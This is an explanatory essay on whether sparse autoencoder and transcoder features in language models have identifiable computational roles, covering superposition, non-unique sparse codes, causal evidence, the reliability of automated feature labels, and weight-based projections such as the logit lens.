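# Do learned features in language models have identifiable computational roles?

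## What is a feature dictionary, and what would count as a feature having a role?

A feature dictionary is a list of directions that researchers learn from the internal activations of a neural network, usually a language model. Each entry, called a feature, consists of a rule for when it is active and a direction that it adds to the model's activations when it is. Many papers call features "latents" instead. People can often name a feature by reading the passages on which it is active. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three dictionaries on Claude 3 Sonnet, then a production model of the AI company Anthropic. The largest dictionary had about 34 million features, including one that was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge and another on discussions of neuroscience.

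A name like "Golden Gate Bridge" describes when a feature is active, but the model may not use that feature for anything. Levine (2026) raises this concern in *Math for AI Safety*, a survey for mathematicians: either the method recovers features that the network uses, or it imposes a new coordinate system that only makes the activations easier to describe.

*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), a paper on causal claims in interpretability research, lists four things that researchers have meant by "feature": a single neuron, a direction in activation space, a dictionary entry, and a node in a circuit. The dictionary entry is now the most common meaning.

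### From tokens to logits

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and outputs a probability for each possible next token. Each token position has a vector, which in a large model is a list of several thousand numbers, and each layer in turn updates these vectors. Nearly all current models are transformers, which have two kinds of layers. Attention layers carry information from one position to another. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers work on each position separately. They multiply the vector by a matrix of weights, add a constant, apply a fixed nonlinear function to each coordinate of the result, and map the outcome back to the original size. A neuron is one coordinate of the vector just before it is mapped back.

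Layers do not overwrite the vector. They add to it. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, gives a simplified form of the update:

new r(t) = r(t) + Attn(r)(t) + MLP(r(t))

Here r(t) is the vector at position t, and the running sum is called the residual stream. Every layer reads from this stream and adds to it, so we can ask what any component reads from it and which direction it writes back. The formula omits normalisation, a rescaling that real transformers apply to the vector before a layer reads it.

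After the last layer, the model takes the dot product of the vector with a fixed output vector for each token in its vocabulary. The result is the token's logit, a score that softmax turns into a probability. So when a layer adds a direction to the stream that lines up with the output vector for "Paris", it raises the logit of "Paris", unless later layers cancel it.

### Superposition

The neuron is the obvious candidate for a working part, since the architecture supplies it ready-made. Unfortunately many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Zhao's illustration is a neuron that fires for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on context. A name for such a neuron would be a list. (Neurons still have their defenders, and the case for them is not closed.)

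A possible explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are almost perpendicular. No set of coordinate axes can match all of these directions, so each neuron, which is one axis, responds slightly to many features.

Levine has a small picture of it. Take five features in a two-dimensional space, with their directions forming a regular pentagon. If features 1 and 2 both fire at strength 1, the activation is the sum of their two directions. Projecting that sum back onto direction 1 should return 1, and it returns 1.31, because neighbouring directions stand 72° apart and feature 2 leaks into the reading. Had features 1 and 3 fired, which stand 144° apart, the reading would have been 0.19 and feature 1 would have all but vanished. In general, as Zhao writes it, the reading for feature i is

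xᵢ + Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ) xⱼ, summing over every other feature j

where xᵢ is the true strength of the feature and wᵢ its unit-length direction. Everything after the first term is interference. The sum stays small if few features are active at once and the active ones overlap little, so rare features are cheap to pack together and common ones are expensive.

This problem is less severe in spaces with many dimensions. Levine notes that the number of directions whose mutual overlaps stay below a fixed limit grows exponentially with the dimension, so a space of several thousand dimensions has room for a vast number. Later layers must also be able to recover the features, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, reports that the width needed depends on how they do so. In theoretical models, a single linear map that recovers every combination of active features needs a width nearly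 quadratic in the number active at once, while a search for the smallest set of features that explains the activations can succeed with a width linear in that number.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, list superposition among the field's "core hypotheses". *Representational Capacity* (2026) goes further and treats dictionary studies as direct empirical evidence for superposition in real language models, arguing that the features found far outnumber the dimensions and so must sit at near-right angles. But researchers choose the number of entries before training the dictionary, so having more entries than dimensions is partly a result of that choice, which weakens the argument. The evidence would be better if the surplus entries turned out to do separate jobs in the model, but whether they do is still in doubt.

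### How researchers learn a dictionary

If superposition is right, a researcher holding a trained network has the sums and lacks the parts. Each recorded activation is a mixture of a few directions in some proportions, and both the directions and the proportions are unknown. Finding them together is the problem of dictionary learning. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rebuilds a model's activations from a few active features at a time. Templeton and colleagues give the standard form. For an activation x, the encoding step computes how active each feature is:

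fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

The vector eᵢ is the encoder direction of feature i, the thing the feature reads from the activation; bᵢ is a learned constant; and ReLU replaces any negative number with zero. The decoding step then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum:

x̂ = c + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

The vector dᵢ is the decoder direction, the thing the feature writes back, and c is another learned constant. Training adjusts all of these numbers to make the following loss small on average:

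‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which grows with the total amount of feature activity, and λ sets its strength. Without the penalty, every feature could be slightly active on every token. The penalty includes the factor ‖dᵢ‖, the length of the decoder direction, because otherwise training could lower the penalty and keep the same reconstruction by shrinking all the activities and lengthening all the directions.

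Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of 1, 4 and 34 million features. In each, fewer than 300 features were active per token on average, and these explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to about a third unexplained. Over a sample of ten million tokens, roughly 65% of the features in the largest dictionary were never active, compared with about 2% in the smallest.

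Later designs differ mainly in how they keep the code sparse:

- A ReLU SAE zeroes the negative values and leaves it to the L1 penalty to push small positive ones down to zero.
- A TopK SAE keeps the k largest values on each input and zeroes the others, so it needs no penalty.
- A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each feature, zeroes anything below it and passes anything above it unchanged.

A transcoder has the same encoder and decoder structure as an SAE, but it learns to predict an MLP layer's output from that layer's input. An SAE feature therefore describes the model's state at one point, whereas a transcoder feature stands in for part of the layer's computation. Its encoder direction detects a pattern in the layer's input, and its decoder direction contributes to the predicted output. This is closer to what one wants from a working part, but a transcoder can match a layer's outputs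 without computing them the way the layer does.

### One activation, two sets of parts

A toy case with three features in two dimensions shows what a dictionary can and cannot settle. Let the decoder directions be d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8), each of length 1, and suppose the model produces the activation (2.2, 1.6). One way to build it is

1·d₁ + 2·d₃ = (1, 0) + (1.2, 1.6) = (2.2, 1.6)

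with features 1 and 3 active. Now take a token whose output vector is u = (0.5, 1). Its logit is 0.5 × 2.2 + 1 × 1.6 = 2.7. Setting feature 3 to zero leaves the activation (1, 0) and a logit of 0.5, a fall of 2.2. It looks as though feature 3 does most of the work of promoting this token, and feature 1 rather little.

But 2.2·d₁ + 1.6·d₂ also equals (2.2, 1.6), so it reconstructs the activation just as exactly, with the same number of active features. In this version, feature 3 is inactive and has no effect, feature 2 contributes the most, and feature 1 contributes more than twice as much as before.

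| Code | L1 cost | Logit falls by, without d₁ | without d₂ | without d₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1·d₁ + 2·d₃ | 3.0 | 0.5 | 0 | 2.2 |
| 2.2·d₁ + 1.6·d₂ | 3.8 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 0 |

Every number in the table is a correct result of removing a feature. Both rows use the same model and activation, and differ only in how the activation is divided into parts.

The L1 penalty is 3 for the first code and 3.8 for the second, so an SAE with that penalty would favour the first. The penalty depends only on the total size of the coefficients, however the model produced the activation. If one earlier layer had written 2.2·d₁ and another had written 1.6·d₂, the first code would still have the lower penalty, but it would misrepresent where the activation came from. A TopK SAE with k = 2 has no penalty term, so its loss would be zero for either code. If the design permits negative values, as one recent variant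 of TopK does, a third code is possible, roughly 3.67·d₃ − 1.33·d₂, in which removing feature 3 lowers the logit by about 4.

The example leaves out later layers and normalisation. A feature in the middle of a real model affects the logits mostly through later layers, which can amplify, transform or cancel it. With normalisation, removing one feature also changes the scale of everything else in the vector.

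The toy dictionary is also far more crowded than a real activation space, with three directions in a plane. The general condition for a unique code uses the dictionary's spark, the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) gives the classical result that if the spark exceeds 2m, no activation has two different codes with m or fewer active features. In the toy dictionary, any two directions are linearly independent but all three together are dependent, so the spark is 3. This guarantees that codes with one active feature are unique, but not codes with two.

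Thousands of dimensions leave much more room, but they do not guarantee a unique choice of active features. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that, for some dictionaries, any continuous encoder that uses every feature has an alternative that reconstructs equally well but activates different features on some share of the inputs. So agreeing on the feature directions is not enough to determine which features are active.

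According to the same paper, however, codes become nearly unique if any few directions that occur together behave almost as though they were at right angles, so that the length of the rebuilt vector stays close to the length of its code. The toy dictionary violates this condition as badly as possible, because the code (0.6, 0.8, −1) has a length of about 1.41 but rebuilds the zero vector. Because ordinary SAEs change from one training run to the next, Nelson and colleagues altered the TopK design with this condition in mind. They found that the dictionaries it learned approximately satisfied the condition on the combinations that occurred in their data.

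### What a role consists of

A feature has a computational role if something identifiable turns it on, its activation changes something in later parts of the model, and some behaviour of the model depends on that change.

Grammatical number, which Levine uses to explain a related point, is a useful example. After "The keys on the table", a model should give "are" a higher logit than "is". A dictionary feature that fires when the subject is plural would pass the first test. To pass the second, the feature would have to change something later in the model, such as the two logits directly or the input to an attention layer that carries the subject's number forward to the verb. It would pass the third only if removing it made the model's subject-verb agreement worse. A feature could pass only the first test, because the model might keep a trace of plurality that no later computation uses. It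 could also pass the first two and fail the third, because a second route might supply the same information when the feature is removed.

Other researchers make slightly different distinctions. Templeton and colleagues tested their features for specificity (the concept is reliably present in the text when the feature is active) and influence on behaviour (changing the feature's activity produces relevant behaviour). *From Input to Output* (2026) describes an automatic system that interprets a feature by describing its input, its output and how the two connect. In its example, a feature fires on "cat" and "kitten" and promotes "cute" and "lovely" when amplified. The connecting statement is that the feature responds to cats and biases the model towards affectionate expression.

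That connection adds information, since good accounts of a feature's input and output may not explain each other. But the output description only shows what the feature can do when an experimenter amplifies it, while the third part of a role concerns what the model does with the feature at its ordinary strength. Zhao draws the distinction in terms of necessity and sufficiency. Ablation, which sets a feature to zero, suggests that the feature was necessary for a behaviour on the inputs tested. Steering artificially raises or lowers the feature's activity. It suggests that the direction is sufficient in that context, but it may bypass whatever would normally have activated the feature.

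### The ladder of evidence

Joshi and colleagues sort evidence about a model's internals using the causal ladder, a scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Its rungs, from lowest to highest, are association, intervention and counterfactual, and evidence from one rung does not support a claim on a higher one. Their worked example is refusal, where a chat model declines a request.

A researcher gathers associational evidence by running the model on many prompts, recording a layer's activations, and looking for patterns in them. If some pattern predicts whether the model refuses, the researcher can say that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the model represents refusal there, because something in an earlier layer could be causing both the pattern and the refusal. Much of the appeal of feature dictionaries rests on associational evidence. Joshi and colleagues classify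 the SAE itself as associational, as a sparse basis that reconstructs the training activations, along with the feature labels that language models write automatically. Predicting where a feature will fire on new text is a demanding test of a label, but it still only establishes an association.

In an intervention, the experimenter sets part of the activation to a chosen value and runs the rest of the model from there. Ablating and steering a feature are both interventions. If the refusal rate changes, the researcher can say that intervening at this point changes refusal under the conditions tested. The result does not show that this is the only mechanism of refusal, since another pathway might also produce it, or that the effect will hold on a new kind of jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around refusal).

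A counterfactual claim is about a single run that has already happened. For example, if a model complied with a harmful request, a counterfactual claim might be that a particular change to its activations would have made it refuse the same prompt. In Pearl's method for evaluating such claims, the researcher infers the background conditions of the run, changes the variable of interest, and recomputes the outcome with the background conditions held fixed. A successful result supports a claim about that run only. Joshi and colleagues argue that standard interventions include only the second step, and that most counterfactual claims in interpretability are really interventional results described in counterfactual language.

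For language models this seems too strict in one respect. Given the weights and the prompt, a forward pass is effectively deterministic, and an experimenter can repeat it with a single number changed. A second run can therefore show whether a particular logit would have been lower on this prompt with feature 3 at zero. The objection is stronger for questions phrased in concepts, such as whether the model would have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful. An experimenter could edit an activation in many ways to make that condition true, and different edits may give different answers. Joshi and colleagues give a related warning that a measured effect may reflect the strength or source of the experimenter's change.

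In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues had language models annotate 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers. Of the 185 with a valid score, 53.5% used wording that could be read as a stronger causal claim than the method supports. A typical case is an intervention reported with the verb "encodes", or with the definite article in "the circuit". The figure drops to 47.0% if some of these phrases are treated as convention, and the annotating models agreed with each other only moderately. The researchers take the result as a sign of an unsettled vocabulary and say explicitly that it does not show the findings to be unreliable. That seems right, but a reader who sees "this feature encodes deception" in an abstract has about even odds of reading a stronger claim than the experiment supports.

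Even when the evidence comes from the right rung, a second gap opens if several explanations fit it equally well, as Joshi and colleagues describe. This can happen with sparse codes, since several of them can reach similar values of the training loss. In the toy example, the fall of 2.2 on removing feature 3 is sound interventional evidence of what happens when one subtracts 2·d₃ from the activation. To call d₃ a part of the model, one would also need grounds for preferring it to the rival pair d₁ and d₂.

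More varied data can provide some of those grounds. Suppose many other activations lie exactly along (0.6, 0.8), at different strengths. A dictionary with d₃ rebuilds each of them from one feature, while a dictionary without it uses two, always in a ratio of 3 to 4. That would be a good reason to think d₃ reflects a regularity in how the activations vary. We would still need an experiment on the model to find out whether any later layer reads d₃ as a unit or reads the two coordinates separately.

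## What does it show that a feature fires on one kind of text?

Training produces a dictionary without labels. To label a feature, researchers run the model over a large body of text, record where the feature is active, and ask a person or a language model what the active passages have in common. They then test the description on other passages. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) automated the whole procedure in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They recorded activations over 10 million tokens. For each feature, they gave the language model Llama 3.1 70B a set of 40 passages, each 32 tokens long, with the active tokens marked and their activation strengths listed. One feature was active in passages containing "return", "circle back" and "retreat", and its label described words for directional movement or change, often a return or reversal. They estimated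 that labelling a million features this way would cost about $200.

### Scoring a label

A second language model, the scorer, then receives the label and tries to predict where the feature fires. Researchers commonly set it one of three tasks:

- In detection, the scorer reads whole passages and judges which of them activate the feature.
- In fuzzing, each passage has some tokens marked, and the scorer judges whether the marks are on the tokens where the feature fires.
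- In simulation, the scorer predicts the strength of the feature at every token, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual strengths.

Suppose the label is "words for going back", and the scorer reads five passages on which the feature is active and five random ones on which it is not. It picks out four of the active passages and, by mistake, one of the others. It is right about 8 passages out of 10, so the detection score is 0.8, where guessing would give 0.5. For simulation, take one short passage:

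| | they | were | forced | to | retreat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual activation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Predicted activation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

The correlation is 0.94. The scorer missed the weak activation on "to", but the strong token dominates the result.

The detection score is less impressive given how rarely features activate. Paulo and colleagues report that a typical feature activates in fewer than 0.01% of contexts. Among 10,000 ordinary passages, then, about one would activate the feature, but a scorer that wrongly accepts one in five inactive passages would accept about 2,000 others. A test with equal numbers of active and inactive passages doesn't show how far false positives would outnumber correct detections in ordinary text.

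Paulo and colleagues also had people rate how well 81 labels fitted particular passages. Fuzzing scores agreed best with these ratings (a rank correlation of 0.69), followed by simulation (0.60) and detection (0.59).

A feature's score can change a great deal when researchers repeat the test. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored about 250 features per experiment in each of two models while varying the text, the random draw of passages, the labelling model and the wording of the label. They measured reliability as the share of the variation in scores that came from stable differences between features, so a value of 1 would mean that every feature kept its score. When only the random draw changed, reliability was about zero in both models for simulation, and 0.18 and 0.07 for detection. For both scores, the ten best features on one draw overlapped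 with the ten best on another about as much as chance would predict, or less. Fuzzing, the score that had agreed best with human raters, was unreliable even when only the wording of the label changed (0.24 and 0.27).

Average scores were much more stable than scores for single features. Across four bodies of text, the mean detection score in the smaller model stayed between 0.655 and 0.688. Some of the instability in single-feature scores may arise because the features differ little in how well anyone can label them, which also lowers this measure of reliability. Either way, a single feature's score deserves little trust unless someone has repeated the test on new passages.

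### The Arabic-script feature

For a few features, researchers can check the label without relying on a language model's judgement. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained a dictionary of 4,096 features on the MLP layer of a one-layer transformer at Anthropic. One feature seemed to fire on Arabic script, including text in Farsi and Urdu. Arabic characters occupy known blocks of Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, so the researchers could score any string s by a formula:

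log [ P(s | Arabic script) / P(s) ]

The score is high when the string is much more likely in Arabic-script text than in the training data as a whole.

They used this score to measure the feature's specificity. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature fired, about 620 times its ordinary share. They also examined the feature's sensitivity, or how often it fires on Arabic script. It did not fire on five examples of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, but another feature specific to Arabic script fired in exactly those places. When the tokenizer had split a character into several tokens, the feature usually fired only on the last one. Over 40 million tokens, the correlation between the feature's activity and the Arabic score was 0.74, which reflects both specificity and sensitivity.

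Such a correlation depends on the quality of the formula as well as the feature. A DNA feature in the same dictionary had a correlation of 0.8 with its formula, but the feature also fired on DNA sequences containing spaces or punctuation, which the formula missed.

The 81% is an average over all activation strengths. Only 25% of the tokens were Arabic script when the feature was barely active, compared with 98% when its activation was above 5. Someone who read only the strongest examples would have concluded that the label was close to perfect. Bricken and colleagues warn that many polysemantic neurons look just as specific when one reads only their top examples.

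They therefore sampled passages from 11 evenly spaced levels of activation. One of them then rated how well each level fitted a single interpretation, without knowing whether the passages came from a feature or a neuron. On a scale where anything above 8 counted as quite interpretable, the median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons. So features were more interpretable than neurons even when the sample went beyond the top examples, though the stronger levels fitted their interpretations better than the weaker ones.

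In a one-layer model, it is reasonable to think that weak activations hardly matter, because a feature's effect on the logits is roughly proportional to its activation. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that for deeper models this argument rests on conjecture.

Paulo and colleagues found a related trade-off in automatic labels. Labels written from the strongest examples were concise and good at excluding inactive passages, but they missed many of the weaker activations. Labels written from the whole range of activations could be too broad to be useful. If a researcher both writes and scores a label using only the strongest examples, the score won't reflect the weaker activations that the label misses.

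The Arabic test works because a formula can identify Arabic text. No such formula exists for discussions of neuroscience, so Templeton and colleagues, who studied features in Claude 3 Sonnet, had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well the text matched a feature's label, from 0 (completely irrelevant) to 3 (the feature cleanly identifies the text). They used only text on which the feature was already active, so the ratings measure specificity alone. A feature that fired on only a tenth of all neuroscience passages could still be rated 3.

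### Looking for counterexamples

Random inactive passages are easy to tell apart from active ones, so even a vague label can pass a test that uses them. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) made the test harder by choosing inactive sentences that resemble active ones. For the label "words for going back", one might choose a sentence about travel that does not activate the feature. The harder test exposed biases in existing labelling methods, whose explanations tended to be too broad and to overlook features with several meanings. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi improved the labels by dividing each one into components and refining it over several rounds with a tree-based method.

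Several research groups have looked for reasoning features by comparing each feature's activity on step-by-step reasoning with its activity on other text. But written reasoning has its own style, with many words like "wait", "first" and "let", so a feature that detects the style would pass this comparison as easily as one that tracks the reasoning.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical reason to expect the style detectors. In its simplified model, an activation on reasoning text is the sum of a fixed cue of strength a along one direction and a random part of typical length b, spread evenly over many other directions. The best code under an L1 penalty λ shrinks every coefficient by λ/2 and zeroes any smaller than λ/2. For example, suppose a and b are both 1, λ is 0.4, and the random part is spread over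 100 directions. The cue's coefficient falls from 1 to 0.8, so the code keeps 64% of the cue's squared length. The random part's coefficients are typically around 0.1, below the cutoff of 0.2, so most of them become zero and the code keeps only about 1% of that part's squared length on average.

The model partly assumes its conclusion, since it treats everything about reasoning except the cue as random variation. If particular reasoning steps recurred and each had its own direction, a dictionary could represent them as efficiently as the cue. Ma and colleagues present the mathematics only to motivate their experiments.

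They first took the maximum activation of each feature on each of 1,000 reasoning texts and 1,000 ordinary texts, all cut to 64 tokens. For every feature they computed Cohen's d, the difference between its average maximum on the two kinds of text divided by the pooled standard deviation, and kept the 100 features with the largest values. They did this for several layers and models, and for two collections of reasoning text, one of hard mathematics problems and one of general questions. In the Gemma 3 models, only 11 to 32 of the top 100 features for one collection were also in the top 100 for the other, which is some evidence against the idea that this method finds features for reasoning in general.

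Next, Ma and colleagues tested each feature by token injection. They found the tokens that activated it most strongly and inserted a few into ordinary text, for example three in a passage of 64. In the main experiments, this raised the activation of 45% to 90% of the features by at least 0.2 standard deviations, depending on the model, layer and collection. Between 23% and 66% rose by at least 0.8, conventionally a large effect. The 0.2 threshold is generous, because the researchers tried eight ways of inserting tokens and counted the most effective one. They also used untouched text as the baseline, so inserting unrelated tokens might have produced some of the smaller rises. Two older models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, depended less on single tokens, and no more than 8% of their features reached the 0.8 threshold.

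For each feature that resisted the injection, another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, searched for counterexamples. It was given the feature's top tokens and some of the reasoning passages that activated the feature most strongly, and it proposed a pattern that might explain them. It then wrote ordinary text containing that pattern, which counted as a counterexample if it drove the feature above half of its maximum activation on the reasoning samples. It also reworded reasoning passages while keeping their meaning, and a paraphrase counted if the activation fell below 5% of that maximum. The search ran for up to ten rounds and stopped early once it had three counterexamples of each kind.

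One feature in Gemma 3 4B fired on step-by-step working, such as multiplying 63 by 4 and then by 100. Gemini generated the hypothesis that the feature detected wording about handling things one at a time, such as "separately" and "individually". Consistent with this, the feature fired on instructions for packing fragile china but not on a paraphrase of the multiplication.

| Models | Configurations | Features searched | Survivors |
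|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 3 4B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 14 | 248 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Gemma 2 2B | 6 | 117 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B, with features ranked in two other ways | 2 | 9 | 0 |

Each configuration combines a model, a layer, a collection of reasoning text and a way of ranking features. The researchers searched at most 20 features per configuration, so the main experiments covered 248 of the 364 features that had resisted injection.

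None of the 374 features survived the search, but some of the counterexamples are debatable. One passage counted as ordinary text describes how the writer will review a novel, first identifying the author's objectives and then considering the themes. Many people would call that reasoning. In another case, the original passage worked out how to answer a question about current AI research, but the paraphrase only listed recent trends. The deliberation was gone, so the feature's failure to fire on the paraphrase proves little. It would help to know how many features with uncontroversial labels, such as Arabic script, survive the same search.

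Ma and colleagues also ran a small steering experiment on the three top-ranked features in one layer of Gemma 3 12B. Amplifying them never improved accuracy on competition mathematics or graduate-level science questions. In the abstract, they call the changes minimal, but amplifying one feature cut accuracy on the science questions from 37.9% to 13.6%. They do not treat steering as a reliable test of whether a feature represents reasoning.

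They limit their conclusion to single features chosen by contrast. The experiments don't rule out that a feature responds to both a verbal cue and some aspect of reasoning, or that the model spreads reasoning over many features. But they do make it hard to accept a "reasoning feature" based on a contrast alone.

### Why a label cannot predict an effect

If a feature's label passes repeated tests over the full range of activations and against similar text that doesn't fit the label, we have good evidence that the model's activations at that point contain the information the label describes, and that the feature detects it. That is enough for some purposes, such as monitoring a model for a topic.

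But this evidence is still correlational, so it cannot show what the model would do without the feature. If a researcher replaced the weights in every layer after the dictionary with random numbers, each label would keep the same score.

A feature can fire on one kind of text even if the layers before the dictionary have learned nothing. When Bricken and colleagues shuffled the weights of their transformer and trained a new dictionary on it, many features fired on a single token, such as "file" or "nature". Those features would be easy to label, although most of the others made little sense. The researchers therefore also examined the Arabic feature's output weights and removed the feature from the model. In *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, Khera still describes the validation of features as "largely correlational" and proposes a statistical test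 based on ablations.

For the same reason, a failed label does not show that a feature has no computational role. A feature that fires on "First, I need to" may be a poor detector of reasoning and still help the model continue in orderly steps. In Gemma 2 9B, Paulo and colleagues found a feature that made the model produce words associated with reputation when active. They could find no simple description of the text that activated it, and its detection score was only 0.6. Among the features they tested in that layer, those with lower fuzzing scores had a slight tendency to have effects on the output that were easier to describe.

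## Can a feature's job be read from the model's weights?

A description of a feature based on the model's weights can include the layers after the dictionary, which a label describing when the feature fires leaves out. Researchers can estimate what switches a feature on and what it changes by multiplying the feature's directions by the model's weights, without running the model on any text. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, did this for SAE features in three open models: Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B.

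### Four projections

Two of their calculations relate features to tokens. When a token enters a transformer, the model looks up a fixed vector for it, called its embedding, and puts that vector in the residual stream. The dot product of the embedding with a feature's encoder direction estimates how strongly the token would push the feature towards firing. At the model's output, the dot product of the feature's decoder direction with a token's output vector estimates how much the feature raises that token's logit.

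The other two concern attention. An attention layer contains several heads. At each position, a head multiplies the residual stream vector by one matrix to get a query and by another to get a key, so a feature that writes to the residual stream changes the query and the key at its position. The head scores how much one position attends to another by taking the dot product of the first position's query with the second position's key. A softmax then turns these scores into shares that add up to 1.

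| Projection | Formula | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder onto embeddings | eᵢ · aₜ | Which input tokens switch the feature on? |
| Decoder onto output vectors | N(dᵢ) · uₜ | Which next tokens does the feature promote? |
| Decoder onto queries | qᵢ = N′(dᵢ) W_Q | When the feature is active at a position, how does it change where that position attends? |
| Decoder onto keys | kᵢ = N′(dᵢ) W_K | When the feature is active at a position, how does it change the attention that position receives? |

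Here aₜ is the embedding of token t and uₜ its output vector. N is the normalisation before the output step, and N′ is the one before the next attention layer. The matrices W_Q and W_K belong to one head in that layer.

For feature 0 in the layer-27 dictionary of Gemma-2-9B, the ten tokens with the highest output scores are "freezer" (in two forms), "refrigeration", "ice", "chilled", "coldest", "cold", "refrigerated", "frozen" and "freezing". One would guess that the feature makes the model more likely to write about cold things.

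The ten scores, which run from 75.6 down to 65.0, rank the tokens but are much larger than the feature's actual effect on their logits. Normalising a decoder direction on its own stretches it to the length of a whole residual vector, whereas on real text the feature is one contribution among many. When Liu and Deng removed features of this kind in layers 25 and 30, the logit of the top token typically changed by 1.2 and 2.1, respectively.

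### The logit lens

The logit lens is an older technique that multiplies an intermediate vector by the output vectors. In *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens*, Bloom and Lin (2024) applied it to features in layer 8 of GPT-2 small and looked at the scores of all tokens rather than only the top few. For most features, the scores formed a bell curve with a few outliers, which were often related words. Other features promoted about half the vocabulary and suppressed the rest, depending on whether a token began with a space or a capital letter. The sample passages for one feature gave little idea of its purpose, but its scores showed that it promoted tokens without a leading space.

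A short list of top tokens can therefore mislead. For another feature, the list suggested two-letter capitals with a leading space, while the full distribution suggested all-capital tokens in general. Bloom and Lin also warn that the logit lens captures only a feature's direct effect on the logits. It misses any effect the feature has through later layers.

In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025), Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues turned such lists into written descriptions. In one method, a language model described a feature from the tokens at the top and bottom of the feature's logit-lens ranking. In the other, they amplified the feature on random passages, and the language model described the tokens whose logits changed most. They compared both with the usual descriptions, which are written from the text that activates the feature most strongly.

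To test a description, the researchers had the model write text with the feature amplified, then with each of two random features amplified. A judge model tried to pick the set of texts that matched the description, with a one-in-three chance of guessing correctly. For residual-stream features in Gemma-2-2B, it succeeded for 49% of the usual descriptions, 57% of the logit-lens descriptions and 55% of those based on amplification. The usual descriptions were better at predicting which inputs would activate the feature. Combining the sources gave the best results on both tests for most types of feature.

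Gur-Arieh and colleagues also read the activation-based and logit-lens descriptions of 100 features side by side:

- In 41 cases the two descriptions were similar.
- In 23 they covered different aspects of the feature and made more sense together.
- In 23 the logit-lens description was more general.
- In 13 they had no clear relation.

One feature fired on text about business competition and promoted the idea of war, as in "trade war" and "bidding war", so it needs both descriptions. The comparison covered only descriptions that had passed both the input and the output tests, so agreement across all features may well be lower.

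The logit-lens ranking can also help find inputs that activate features that never fired on the available text. Prompts built from the output-side tokens and descriptions activated 62% of such features in the residual stream, but only 9% in MLP layers. Gur-Arieh and colleagues note that vocabulary tokens may describe some features poorly, such as those that track position in the text.

### A test for coherent tokens

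Liu and Deng wanted to sort whole dictionaries automatically, so they replaced the reader of the token list with three measurements. A feature passes if its top ten tokens are similar in spelling, if their embeddings point in similar directions, and if a few tokens dominate the scores of the top hundred. (They measure the last of these by entropy, which is low when the scores are concentrated.) The freezer feature passes all three:

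| Measurement | Freezer feature | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling similarity | 0.315 | above 0.195 |
| Cosine similarity of embeddings | 0.424 | above 0.332 |
| Entropy of the top 100 | 0.084 | below 0.550 |

On the output side, 24.0% of the features in Gemma-2-2B and 25.6% of those in Gemma-2-9B passed all three measurements. These percentages depend on the cut-offs, so they don't show that a quarter of the features have a meaning. Liu and Deng set each cut-off at the median of one layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model, so half the features in that layer pass each measurement. An eighth of them would pass all three if the measurements were unrelated, and half would if the measurements ranked the features identically. With the cut-offs at the 25th percentile instead, about 50% of Gemma features passed, and at the 75th only about 10%.

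How the pass rate varies with depth depends much less on the cut-offs. Across that range, the output-side depth profiles had a rank correlation of at least 0.95 with the originals.

Passing does not guarantee that a feature's tokens share a meaning, either. One feature in the same layer as the freezer feature passed with tokens such as "Ex", "exh", "EXC" and "eks", which seem to share only a sound or a few letters. Liu and Deng checked their test against a language model that judged whether each feature's top five tokens had one coherent meaning. Agreement was high, with an average kappa of 0.83 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). But they included only features that passed all three measurements or failed all three, which left out the mixed cases, where one would expect the most disagreement.

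A feature with a simple effect on the output can also fail. For example, Bloom and Lin's features that promote half the vocabulary would probably fail, because their effect is spread over thousands of tokens.

### Input features and output features

In both Gemma models, the pass rate was high in the early layers, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end. This U-shape appeared whether Liu and Deng projected the decoder directions onto output vectors or the encoder directions onto embeddings.

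In Llama, almost no features passed the output-side test in the earliest layers, but more than half passed in the last. The input-side pass rate was very high in the earliest layers and negligible after the first third of the model. Early features seem to recognise incoming tokens and late ones to predict the next token.

The models differ because Gemma 2 uses the same vector for a token's embedding and its output vector, while Llama-3.1-8B uses separate ones. In the Gemma-2-9B dictionaries, a feature's encoder and decoder directions are also similar, with an average cosine of about 0.8. As a result, a feature that detects a word can look as though it predicts that word.

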